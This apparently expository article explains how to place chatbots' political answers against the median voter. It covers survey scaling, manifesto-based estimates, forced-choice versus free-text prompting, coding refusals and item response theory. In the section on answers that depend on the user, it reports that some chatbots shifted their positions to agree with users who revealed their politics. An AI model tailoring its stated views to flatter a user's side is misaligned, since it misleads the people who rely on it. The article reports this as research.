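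Sampling error is the part of the uncertainty that comes from interviewing some people and not others. For a simple random sample of n people, the true median lies, with 95% confidence, between two percentiles of the sample:

50 ± 98/√n

With 60,000 respondents, the range runs from the 49.6th percentile to the 50.4th. With 1,000, it runs from about the 47th to the 53rd, and with 40, the minimum that Bafumi and Herron accepted for a state, from about the 35th to the 65th. Weighting usually widens these ranges somewhat.

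The distance between the two percentiles on the scale depends on how many people are near the middle. Voters in Bafumi and Herron's data form two humps with a dip between them, so a few percentiles cover more distance than they would in an electorate with one central hump. The error is still tiny for a national survey the size of the CES. Different question wording or a different population can easily move the median by more than that.

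### Voters and Congress in one space

Bafumi and Herron also wanted to compare voters with politicians, so they needed questions that both groups had answered. If each group had its own scale, a score of 0.5 among voters and a score of 0.5 among senators need not be the same position. The 2006 survey therefore asked respondents to vote on real bills, including the renewal of the Patriot Act and a bankruptcy law, as if they were members of Congress. Bafumi and Herron combined these votes with the respondents' other answers, the recorded votes of Congress from 2005 to 2008 and the president's stated positions on bills, and estimated everyone's ideal point together. To give the scale a unit, they fixed one Democratic representative at −1 and one Republican at +1. The method assumes that a bill means the same to a survey respondent as to a legislator.

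Bafumi and Herron found that the median member of the House of Representatives was to the right of the median voter before the 2006 election and to the left after it, which gave Democrats control. They call this leapfrogging. The median senator also started on the right but moved closer to the median voter. Individual senators were far from the middle of their own states. Bafumi and Herron made 144 comparisons between a senator and the state's median voter, across 36 states and two Congresses, and in every one the gap was too large for statistical error to explain.

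Politicians are therefore a poor substitute for voters. A chatbot at the median voter's position would have been left of the House median in 2006 and right of it in 2007.

The finding about the House is less secure than the one about individual senators. An earlier draft, *Preference Aggregation, Representation, and Elected American Political Institutions* (Bafumi and Herron, 2007), used the same survey and concluded that both chambers represented the median voter very well after the election. It had only the first four months of the new Congress's votes and used somewhat different survey questions. The estimated distance between the House and the survey respondents changed between the two versions even though the respondents were the same. A chatbot's distance from the median can be just as sensitive to the choice of items, so an evaluator should recalculate it with some of them left out.

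### Estimating the median from manifestos and votes

Many countries have no survey like the CES, and even more have none that goes back decades. In 1998 the political scientists HeeMin Kim and Richard Fording proposed a way to estimate the median without surveying voters. It uses only each party's vote share and its position on a scale from −100 (far left) to 100 (far right). Researchers obtain the position by classifying the statements in the party's manifesto.

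The method assumes that people vote for the nearest party. The border between two neighbouring parties' voters must then lie halfway between the parties' positions. The median voter belongs to the party whose votes take the running total, counted from the left, past 50%. manifestoR's *Median Voter position*, the documentation of a software package for manifesto data, gives the formula for the last step:

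m = L + ((K − C) / F) × W

In this formula, m is the median, L is the left edge of that party's voters, and W is the width of the interval they occupy. F is the party's vote share, C is the combined share of all parties further left, and K is half the total vote. The fraction measures how far across the interval the median voter sits, assuming the party's voters are spread evenly.

Suppose four parties compete.

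| Party | Position | Vote share | Its voters lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | 25% | −100 and −20 |
| B | −10 | 20% | −20 and 5 |
| C | 20 | 35% | 5 and 30 |
| D | 40 | 20% | 30 and 100 |

Parties A and B together have 45% of the vote, so the median voter chose party C. The median voter's estimated position is 5 + ((50 − 45) / 35) × 25, or about 8.6.

The formula's weakness is that it uses party manifestos to estimate voters' positions. If party C publishes a more right-wing manifesto and moves from 20 to 30, and everyone votes as before, the estimated median rises by 5 points to 13.6, even though only the party has moved. People who vote tactically, or out of loyalty to a party that no longer suits them, also distort the result.

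The outermost parties cause a different problem, because the formula spreads their voters to the end of the scale. If there are only two parties, at −10 and 10, and the left-hand one gets 52% of the vote, the median is −3.8. An adjustment by the political scientist Michael McDonald assumes instead that an outer party's voters extend equally far on both sides of it. The left-hand party's voters then run from −20 to 0, and the median is −0.8.

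De Neve's *The median voter data set* extended the Kim and Fording estimates to 50 democracies and added margins of error. The margins don't show whether the method's assumptions hold, and *Measuring the Median*, which tests the method with simulations and opinion surveys, describes those about parties and voters as "unquestionably incorrect, at least some of the time". The choice of method has already changed one conclusion in political science. Earlier research using medians of this type had found that governments tend to follow the median voter, but when Warwick (2010) took the medians from opinion surveys instead, the evidence fitted better with elections as a choice between distinct alternatives. A good survey is a better source than the formula, which is useful where no such survey exists.

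### Who stands in the middle

A middling score can come from moderate views, strong views that cancel out, or careless answers, and political scientists disagree about which is most common.

Fowler and colleagues tried to separate Downsian, Conversian and inattentive respondents using surveys of more than 280,000 people. Their statistical model assigns each respondent to the type that best explains their whole pattern of answers.

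| Type | Chance of a yes to a given question |
|---|---|
| Downsian | Depends on the person's left–right position, as in the item response model |
| Conversian | Differs between questions but is the same for everyone of this type |
| Inattentive | 50% |

Fowler and colleagues classified about 73% of respondents as Downsian and the middle third of these as moderates. They conclude that most people who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers hold centrist views. To check this, they used questions left out of the classification and looked at positions that fewer than 35% of respondents supported. Moderates took these positions less often than liberals or conservatives did.

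Broockman and Lauderdale reply that the model classifies many people as Downsians because of how it defines the alternatives. Downsians can be anywhere on a line, whereas all Conversians must share a single set of probabilities, which amounts to one point. More people will be close to a line than to a point, whatever their political views. If the Conversian point fits people who are left-wing on economics and right-wing on social issues, it won't fit people with the opposite combination, and the model usually places them near the middle of the line.

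Broockman and Lauderdale tested how much this matters by simulating 15,000 people whose views they set themselves. For a third of these people, views in one policy area were unrelated to views in any other. The model labelled 75% of this group as Downsian and 44% as moderates. It labelled only 18% of the true left–right ideologues as moderates, although moderate views on individual issues were equally common in both groups. Broockman and Lauderdale also cite a 2016 study in which, on a typical issue, only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than either party's.

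The simulation convincingly shows that the headcount can't establish how many Americans are centrists, but it doesn't show that there are only a few. The minimum wage questions are better evidence for Fowler and colleagues, because opposing both abolishing the minimum wage and setting it at 15 dollars is a moderate position whatever the model assumes, though this is only one issue. The most direct approach would be to offer people a full range of policies on each issue, including moderate ones, and to ask them more than once.

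If Fowler and colleagues are right, the overall median is a reasonable target for a chatbot, because a chatbot that gives moderate answers on every issue would sound like many people in the middle of the electorate.

If the critics are right, the people in the middle have little in common except their score, and a chatbot could get the same score by holding strong positions that cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues report such offsetting positions in chatbots, which strengthens the case for scoring each issue separately. Each issue has a median position whether or not the critics are right, but that position may not be popular. For example, if 41% of voters hold the left party's position or one further left, 41% hold the right party's position or one further right, and 18% are in between, the median voter is among the 18%.

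### A median that moves

A survey's median describes voters only at the time of the survey. Bafumi and Herron found more liberals than conservatives in their data from late 2006, and they suggest that the Iraq War and a series of Republican scandals may have been responsible. They also mention a tendency for voters to lean against whichever party is in power.

Public opinion can change quickly, as it has on immigration. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans whether immigration should increase, stay the same or decrease.

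| Poll | Increase | Present level | Decrease | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34% | 36% | 28% | Present level |
| 2024 | 16% | 26% | 55% | Decrease |
| 2025 | 26% | 38% | 30% | Present level |

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so its answers don't follow later changes in public opinion unless its developer updates it. A model that favoured the present level of immigration in 2020, 2024 and 2025 would have matched the median voter in the first and last of those years but leaned left in 2024. A newspaper reporting in 2024 that the model had "moved left" would have mistaken a change in voters' views for a change in the model.

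Some of the movement may not reflect a change in what voters want. "Present level" meant different numbers in different years, because immigration rose steeply after 2021 and fell in 2025. A voter who would like a million immigrants a year answers "decrease" when three million arrive and "present level" when one million do, although her ideal point hasn't moved. Conversely, if a model learned to answer "decrease" from text written in 2024, the same answer a year later calls for much lower immigration than it did in 2024. Questions that name an amount or a specific law are safer than questions that refer to the present.

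Following the median over many years is hard because pollsters drop old questions and add new ones. *Estimating the Political Center from Aggregate Data* (McGann, 2014) offers a method, based on an item response model, that works even when most questions aren't asked every year. The simplest way to tell changes in a chatbot from changes in voters is to score each version against both an old median and a current one. Any difference between one version's two scores comes from movement among voters, and any difference between versions scored against the same median comes from the models.

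## Getting answers from a chatbot that can be scored

The next step is to give the chatbot the same items. When a survey offers voters "support" and "oppose", most pick one. A chatbot may do the same, but it may also write four paragraphs on both sides or decline to answer, and a small change in the request can change which it does. The evaluator therefore has to decide which answers count as the chatbot's position and how to handle answers that don't contain one.

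### What a chatbot's position could be

Voters who have thought about an issue have an ideal point before an interviewer asks about it, but Aldahoul and colleagues doubt that a language model has anything comparable. In their account, a model has many answer patterns, one for each combination of role, instructions and other settings, and any test samples only one of them. If so, "left of the median voter" means something like "left of the median voter when told to answer as a US voter, in one word".

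Another option is to average over many prompts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gives each model the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations, which differ in language, instructions, answer format, order of the options and several other features. The variation in the scores then splits into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the score and s is the prompt configuration. The first term is the variation in the score across repeated runs of the same prompt. The second is the variation in the average score across prompts.

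Suppose a left-wing answer scores −1 and a right-wing answer +1. With one wording, a model gives the left-wing answer 90% of the time, for an average of −0.8. With another wording, it gives that answer 30% of the time, for an average of +0.4. The average across the two wordings is −0.2. The variance is 0.36 within the first wording and 0.84 within the second, for an average of 0.60, and the variance between the two wordings is 0.36. An evaluator who runs only the first wording a thousand times will report a left-wing score of −0.8 with a tiny margin of error, even though the second wording would have produced a right-wing score.

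*Navigating the digital spectrum* found that the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores. Averaging scores across prompts makes the result depend less on one arbitrary wording, but somebody still has to choose the set of wordings, and the average may not describe any conversation that people actually have. Studies should therefore report the spread across prompts alongside the average.

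### Forced choice

Most early tests used forced choice, which makes the model pick one of a few fixed answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had done this. They then gave the test's 62 propositions to ten models without telling them to choose. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and even the model that picked one most often didn't do so for about a quarter of the propositions.

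Of 100 unusable replies the researchers read, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 refused outright. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, so all 100 were invalid.

Pressure worked on only some models. One prompt claimed that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose, and another added that the user's grandmother would die. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to choose but stopped complying when the prompt included these threats. The GPT-4 models hardly ever chose, whatever the prompt.

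Röttger and colleagues also asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write about each proposition in free text, for example as a blog post. On roughly one proposition in three, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in free text. The reverse never happened. These models are long out of date, but the study remains the classic demonstration that forced answers can differ from free ones. Röttger and colleagues concluded that if a model takes sides only because the test makes it, the side it takes is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

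The one-way change may be a case of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with any statement presented, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists as a risk of multiple choice. A model with this bias appears to lean whichever way most of the questionnaire's statements lean. Writing half of the statements in each direction reduces the problem. The order of the options also matters. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the version of Mistral Nemo without chat training chose the first option on every item, so reversing the options reversed its apparent politics.

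In 2024, even small changes in wording had large effects on models' scores. When Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral 7B how it "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 on a scale from −10 to 10. Such changes shifted the models' scores by more than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

Researchers still use forced choice, for two good reasons. The first is scale. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) collected millions of responses, which would have been impractical with free text. Forced choice also matches the format in which voters answered. The median voter's position comes from people who had to choose between "support" and "oppose", so a chatbot that may write an essay instead is not answering under the same conditions.

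Evaluators still have to push newer chatbots to choose an answer. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and repeated the instruction up to five times if a chatbot refused to choose. Most chose after one or two reminders. Google's Gemini never did, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused and sometimes said that it was choosing at random because the user insisted. Recording that random choice as a political position doesn't measure the chatbot's bias.

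The researchers asked every question three times and used the most common answer, or the median if all three differed. They acknowledge that this hides inconsistency. For example, "strongly disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree" have the same median as three answers of "agree". Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab, gave differing answers to 42.5% of the questions, so its conservative score was less firm than it appeared.

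### Role prompts

Aldahoul and colleagues combined forced choice with a role prompt, an instruction to answer as someone else. For the comparison with voters, they began the prompt with "Pretend you are a U.S. voter being surveyed about your political preferences" and asked for a one-word answer. In the other versions, they told the model to answer as a member of the House of Representatives or a Supreme Court judge.

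A role prompt gets answers from some models that otherwise decline to express opinions. But it also changes the question from which policy is better to what a voter might say, which varies by voter. A model that imitated the median voter perfectly would have a bias score of zero even if it gave one-sided advice in ordinary use.

To find out how much the role mattered, Aldahoul and colleagues changed the prompt and compared the new answers with the old ones on 92 survey items. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

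κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items with the same answer under both prompts, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. If a model supports half of the proposals under each prompt, p_e is 50%, and a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of the answers match and about 14 of the 92 differ.

The average kappa was 0.77 when the new prompt kept the voter role but replaced "pretend" with a verb such as "imagine". It was 0.72 when the prompt had no role, and 0.62 when it told the model to answer "as an LLM". Removing the role changed the answers only slightly more than rewording it did. This is good evidence that, for most of these models, the role doesn't create the political pattern.

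However, those averages cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the items under every prompt. The other ten are the most likely to depend on the role. Including those whose kappa is defined lowers the average to 0.62 without a role and 0.53 "as an LLM". Three Gemini models gave no codable answers to compare under the "as an LLM" prompt. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most left-wing models when it played a voter, but without the role there was no item on which its old and new answers could both be coded, so its position may exist only in the role.

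Aldahoul and colleagues counted refusals as a third type of answer alongside "support" and "oppose", so a low kappa can mean either that a model refused under only one of the prompts or that it switched sides. Under the "as an LLM" prompt, GPT-OSS 120B had a kappa of only 0.31, but this rose to 0.84 on the items where it took a side both times, so the inconsistency came mostly from refusals. GPT 5.4 took a side on almost every item under both prompts, yet its kappa on those items was 0.49, so it often switched sides. Scoring therefore requires a rule for missing answers with GPT-OSS 120B and an average over several prompts with GPT 5.4.

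Kappa also ignores the direction of a change. Suppose 92 answers are each scored −1 or +1, and 14 of them change. If all 14 go from left to right, the model's average position moves by 0.3. If seven go each way, the average doesn't move. Kappa could be 0.7 in either case, so an evaluator should recalculate the bias score under each prompt.

### Free text

People usually ask chatbots for explanations, advice and drafts rather than survey answers, so free text is closer to ordinary use. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of political issues in that year's Swedish election, had six chatbots produce 146,350 texts. Only 0.9% were refusals, and Gemini's rate was 0.6%. Gemini declined to answer the Brookings quizzes, so a chatbot that won't give an opinion when asked for one may still write a text that expresses one. However, the tasks differed, and the versions of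 Gemini probably did too.

Free text needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide what position each text takes. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4, which matched their own labels for 99% of the texts sampled from Mistral and all of those sampled from GPT-3.5. But it sorted texts only into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", so its labels didn't distinguish mild from strong support. The texts also weren't entirely free, because the prompt told the models to take a clear stance. The prompt's wording still affected the positions they took. GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 of the 62 propositions in one version of the writing task and disagreed with the same 13 in another.

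The larger problem is that open-ended text, such as a blog post, is harder to compare with voters' survey answers. Voters choose from the survey's options themselves, but a judge has to match the chatbot's text to one of them. Any mistakes the judge makes affect the chatbot's score but not the voters' median.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six chatbots that shows how much the instructions matter. It put political questions to each chatbot and sorted the answers into those with only left-leaning arguments, those with only right-leaning arguments and those with both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) summed up the result as evidence that major chatbots are not neutral. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures:

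| Chatbot | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments once. Gemini never did, and presented both sides in the remaining 93% of its answers.

The chatbots answered under an unusual system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's question. It limited them to 30 words at a ninth-grade writing level and banned using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. Thirty words are hardly enough for one argument, let alone two, and an essay often argues for one side.

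A later replication asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the questions again, removing these conditions step by step. Language models judged the answers. On the Post's own answers, one judge agreed with the newspaper's labels in 178 of 180 cases. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38% |
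| Without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34% | 9.3% |
| Without any system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The first three rows use the same questions, so the instructions caused the fall from 80% to 34%. In further runs, mentioning an essay seemed to matter more than the reading level, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Unlike the other rows, the last row uses a smaller set of questions. The replication kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. The Post's scheme treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer to that question, although most Republicans would also reject it.

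Comparing the answers with the median voter would deal with such questions without removing them. If most voters oppose conquest, a chatbot that argues only against it agrees with the median voter, so its answer isn't evidence of a left-wing lean. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to The Decoder, so those answers are to the left of the median voter. The Post's percentages count both kinds of answer as left-leaning.

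The format of a test can change the verdict on a chatbot, as it may have for Gab's Arya. Brookings used forced-choice quizzes and placed Arya at the far right of the scale. When the Post asked for short essays, half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the chatbot between the two tests, but the different questions and format could also account for much of the gap.

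### How to code refusals and balanced answers

Whatever the format, a chatbot will sometimes not take a side. Suppose a chatbot is asked ten yes/no questions. It gives four left-wing answers (−1 each) and one right-wing answer (+1), presents both sides without a conclusion on three questions, and refuses to answer two. The median voter gives seven left-wing answers and three right-wing ones, for an average score of −0.4, which is the reference point.

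| Coding | Calculation | Chatbot's position | Position minus median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers and refusals count as 0 | −3 / 10 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Balanced answers and refusals drop out | −3 / 5 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Balanced answers count as 0, and refusals are a separate outcome | −3 / 8 | −0.375, plus a refusal rate of 20% | +0.025 |

The same ten answers put the chatbot to the right of the median voter, to the left, or almost exactly at the median.

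Counting a refusal as 0 can make a chatbot look biased, because 0 is the midpoint of the scale, not the position of the median voter. A chatbot that refused all ten questions would score 0 and appear to lean right by 0.4. On a list of questions where the median voter leans right, the same refusals would make it appear to lean left.

Dropping the answers avoids this but means the chatbot and the voters are scored on different questions. In the table, the chatbot's −0.60 comes from five questions and the median voter's −0.4 from ten. The evaluator can recalculate the median on the five questions that the chatbot answered, but then two chatbots that refuse different questions are measured against different medians, so their scores are hard to compare. Some chatbots are also left out of the results. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded models from one of their charts if they had answered "neither"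 in more than half of the Supreme Court cases.

Keeping refusals as a separate outcome is the best of these choices because it doesn't invent a position or hide a missing answer. Studies that keep them separate still disagree about balanced answers. The Swedish study places balanced answers in the middle of its five-step scale and counts only refusals separately. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) counts any answer that takes no position as a refusal. Under that rule, the invented chatbot scores −0.60 and takes a side half the time.

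The evaluator can also calculate how much the missing answers could change the chatbot's position. If all five answers that took no side were left-wing, its position would be −0.8. If all five were right-wing, it would be +0.2. The median voter's −0.4 is inside that range, so the evaluator can't tell whether the chatbot is to the left or right of the median voter without making an assumption about those five answers.

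### When there is no position to place

Coding a balanced answer as the midpoint treats it as support for a compromise, which it usually isn't. In the earlier example, voters wanted a minimum wage of between 10 and 15 dollars, and the median was 12. A chatbot that explains the case for 10 dollars and the case for 15 has recommended no wage at all, including 12. The spatial model has no place for this answer, because every point in a policy space is a policy that a person could prefer. If a chatbot consistently answers this way, its distance from the median voter is undefined rather than zero.

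One reply is that forced choice reveals a leaning that balanced answers hide. A chatbot might present both sides whenever it can, yet pick the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose. That leaning could matter when a user asks it to recommend a ballot choice or shorten an article, since these tasks require it to choose or leave something out. The reply is reasonable, but whether choices in a quiz predict those in a summary is an empirical question, and Röttger and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that they do.

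Another reply is that many answers that present both sides still favour one. The replication of the Post test rescored the answers from its most favourable condition with stricter criteria. GPT-5.5 had mentioned arguments from both sides in 81% of those answers, but 73% of all its answers showed at least some preference for the left, either in their conclusion or in the weight they gave each side. Most of these preferences were mild. The judge found no partisan preference in 81% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers.

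The problem is greater for some chatbots than for others. GPT-5.5's answers lean enough for an evaluator to try to place them on a scale, but with Claude Opus 4.8 an evaluator would be placing a minority of the answers and guessing at the rest. Judging how fairly an answer treats the two sides is a different test, whose goal is balance. For a median-voter score, it makes sense to use forced choice, because voters had to choose too, and to report alongside the score how often the chatbot takes a side without being forced to.

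### Answers that depend on the user

Most tests send each question without any history, but ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, measured the effect of that history in real accounts. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their ChatGPT accounts. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

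Two answers to the same question differ a little even when the settings are identical, so the researchers subtracted that variation. For example, if two answers without memory are 0.5 points apart on average, and an answer with memory is 0.6 points from one without, memory accounts for 0.1 points. The researchers measured an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

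The average effect is small, but individual answers sometimes changed a lot. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote gave an outright recommendation, both with memory on. The researchers describe the analysis as preliminary. The audit may miss some personalisation, since a chatbot often has access to a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off.

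Timoneda found much larger differences when users revealed their politics during the conversation. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In each one, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT adjusted its answers to agree with every type of user, Grok did so only for conservatives, and Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude took a position in 35% of conversations with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else.

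These patterns can make an average score misleading. If a chatbot gives liberals left-wing answers and conservatives equally right-wing ones, its average is the same as that of a chatbot that gives everyone centrist answers. If an evaluator drops refusals, Claude's score on abortion comes almost entirely from its conversations with strong conservatives. The language of the question can also change the answer, as Barmettler found with Swiss referendums.

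An evaluator who wants one score can use a fresh account with memory off and report that setup. Repeating the items with users who have revealed left-wing, centrist and right-wing views would show how far the score applies to other people. The extra runs can also reveal changes between versions that a test can't detect if the user never reveals any politics. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals.

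## Putting voters and chatbots on one scale

Once voters and a chatbot have answered the same questions, the evaluator has to turn their answers into positions on one scale. Two standard techniques, principal components analysis and item response theory, use the answers to estimate how much each question should count. Researchers developed both for studying people, and neither guarantees that a chatbot's score means the same as a voter's.

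### Principal components analysis

Principal components analysis scores each respondent by a weighted sum of their answers. The weights are the ones that spread these scores out as much as possible, so questions whose answers tend to go together get the most weight.

Suppose a survey asks about banning assault rifles, limiting carbon emissions and abolishing daylight saving time. Answers to the first two questions have a correlation of 0.6, and answers to the third are uncorrelated with either. If the answers are standardised to the same spread, the first principal component gives the rifle and carbon questions a weight of 0.71 each and the daylight saving question a weight of 0. It accounts for (1 + 0.6) / 3, or 53%, of the variation in the answers.

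Researchers call the resulting scale left–right because Democrats score towards one end and Republicans towards the other, though nothing in the calculation refers to politics. The first component accounts for 32% of the variation in answers to the 46 survey questions that Aldahoul and colleagues took from the 2022 CES. A single score leaves out the other 68%, which includes every opinion that doesn't follow the main party divide.

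### Item response theory

The item response model from the section on survey data has two parameters for each question, and researchers often write it like this:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

It is the same curve as before, with a = β and b = −α/β. This form is useful because b is the point on the scale where yes and no are equally likely.

Suppose a question about making concealed-carry gun permits easier to get has a b of 0.5, with higher numbers further to the right. The table shows the chance of a yes if the question separates left from right well (a = 2) and if it does so poorly (a = 0.5).

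| Position θ | Chance of yes, a = 2 | Chance of yes, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 32% |
| 0 | 27% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 56% |

A chatbot's estimated position is the one that makes its answers most likely. Suppose the chatbot says no to easier permits (a = 2, b = 0.5) and yes to more spending on border security (a = 2, b = −1.5). The chance of that pair of answers is 49% at θ = 0.5, 70% at 0, 78% at −0.5 and 70% at −1, so the estimate is −0.5.

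The method cannot find a best position for a chatbot that gives the left-wing answer to every question, because those answers become more likely the further left the chatbot is placed. Software usually solves this by assuming that extreme positions are rare, but the chatbot's distance from the median then depends partly on that assumption. A better solution is to include some proposals so far to the left that many left-wing voters reject them.

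### Fitting the scale on voters or on everyone

An evaluator can use projection, which estimates the weights from voters' answers alone and then applies them to the chatbots' answers, or joint scaling, which estimates the weights from both groups' answers together. Aldahoul and colleagues used joint scaling for their main comparisons and projection for positions on separate issues.

In joint scaling, the models' answers can change the axis used to measure them. If many models tend to say yes to everything, for example, the axis may partly reflect this tendency instead of politics. The models' influence depends largely on how many are included.

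| Comparison in Aldahoul and colleagues | People | Models | Models' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, 2022 | about 60,000 | 41 | 0.07% |
| Members of Congress | 1,327 | 42 | 3% |
| Supreme Court justices | 16 | 40 | 71% |

Joint scaling and projection should give nearly identical results with 60,000 voters, but with only 16 justices, the models largely determine the joint scale. The researchers anchored the scale with Antonin Scalia on the right and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the left. This fixes the scale's direction, but the models still affect how much each case counts. The resulting scale puts Neil Gorsuch nearer the centre than Anthony Kennedy, who was known as the Court's swing vote. The models' influence may explain this, but the two justices are also hard to compare because they served together for little more than a year.

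Projection avoids this problem but can hide a poor fit. Suppose a model supports anything that sounds likely to make people safer, including stricter gun laws and more police. Even if few voters think this way, projection still gives the model a position, probably near the centre. An evaluator can detect this by calculating how likely the model's answers are at its estimated position, then doing the same for voters at that position. If the model's answers are much less likely than the voters' answers, the scale describes the model badly.

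Projection is the better choice for a median-voter score because the reference point is human, and adding a new chatbot shouldn't change the scores of the other chatbots.

### When the same answer means the same thing

Political scientists faced the same problem when they compared legislators with their constituents. *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?* (Lewis and Tausanovitch, 2013) revisits a 1963 study that correlated the two groups' positions. Christopher Achen objected in 1978 that a correlation doesn't show whether legislators and constituents are close together. If voters in three districts are at 10, 20 and 30 and their representatives are at 60, 70 and 80, the correlation is perfect, but every representative is 50 points from the district's voters.

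Lewis and Tausanovitch argue that joint scaling, which was meant to answer Achen by putting voters and politicians on one scale, is not enough. Asking both groups the same questions creates a common scale only if each question relates to ideology in the same way in both groups. In the item response model, this means that each question's a and b must be the same for both. Bafumi and Herron disagree with Jessee over whether politicians or voters are more extreme, which suggests that shared questions alone don't guarantee a common scale.

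The same condition applies to voters and chatbots. Suppose safety training has made models less likely to endorse anything involving weapons, whatever their other positions, so that b on the concealed-carry question is 2 for models but 0.5 for voters. A voter at θ = 1 says yes 73% of the time, while a model at the same position says yes 12% of the time. Scoring the model with the voters' curve would make it look more left-wing than it does on other questions.

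Psychologists call this differential item functioning, and they have a standard test for it. The evaluator first picks some anchor items that seem to work the same way for both groups, and uses them to estimate everyone's position. The next step is to fit this equation to the answers on the item being tested:

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = c₀ + c₁θ + c₂G + c₃θG

G is 0 for a voter and 1 for a model. If c₂ and c₃ are both 0, the item works the same way for voters and models. A nonzero c₂ shifts the curve for models, and a nonzero c₃ changes its steepness. In the concealed-carry example, c₂ is −3 and c₃ is 0, so the evaluator can drop the item or estimate a separate curve for models.

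The test can't detect a shift that affects every item equally, because the anchors shift too. Such a shift looks exactly like a real move to the left, and perhaps it is one. If ideology is only a pattern in expressed positions, it hardly matters whether caution or conviction produced the answers. The test is therefore most useful for finding individual items that don't fit the rest.

Suitable models are also scarce. A few dozen make a small sample, and several come from the same company. All 41 models in Aldahoul and colleagues' 2022 comparison scored on the Democratic side, so we can't tell from their answers whether an item would work the same way for a right-wing model as for a right-wing voter. Researchers could address this by training some models to be right-wing.

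### Two scales without a median voter

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) trained a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and kept the two originals for comparison. Each of the six models responded to 105 political statements 105 times. Another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement, plus a category for not taking a side.

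Wachter and colleagues fitted one item response model to whether an answer took a side and another to which side it took. The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a side in 93% of its answers and the original Llama in 55%. The partisan versions avoided it in 0.4% to 13%. When the originals took a side, they scored between their liberal and conservative versions. The researchers conclude that ordinary chatbots are less ideological than earlier studies suggested.

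Modelling refusals separately is an improvement, but the conclusion about ideology goes too far. No voters answered the statements, so the scale has no median voter on it. A chatbot could be well to the left of the median voter and still score between a version trained to be liberal and one trained to be conservative. GPT-3.5's position is also based on only 7% of its answers. Each statement has 630 responses, but they come from only six models, so most of the data are repeated answers from the same models. Wachter and colleagues list detecting differential item functioning as an advantage of their approach, but without voters the approach can only compare models with other models.

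Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built their measure from a survey that people have answered. They object that the Political Compass Test is poorly documented and includes irrelevant statements, such as one about astrology. They therefore took statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, and its European counterpart, and labelled each one as left-wing or right-wing. They then calculated two numbers for each model, one for the left-wing statements and one for the right-wing statements:

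Bias = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

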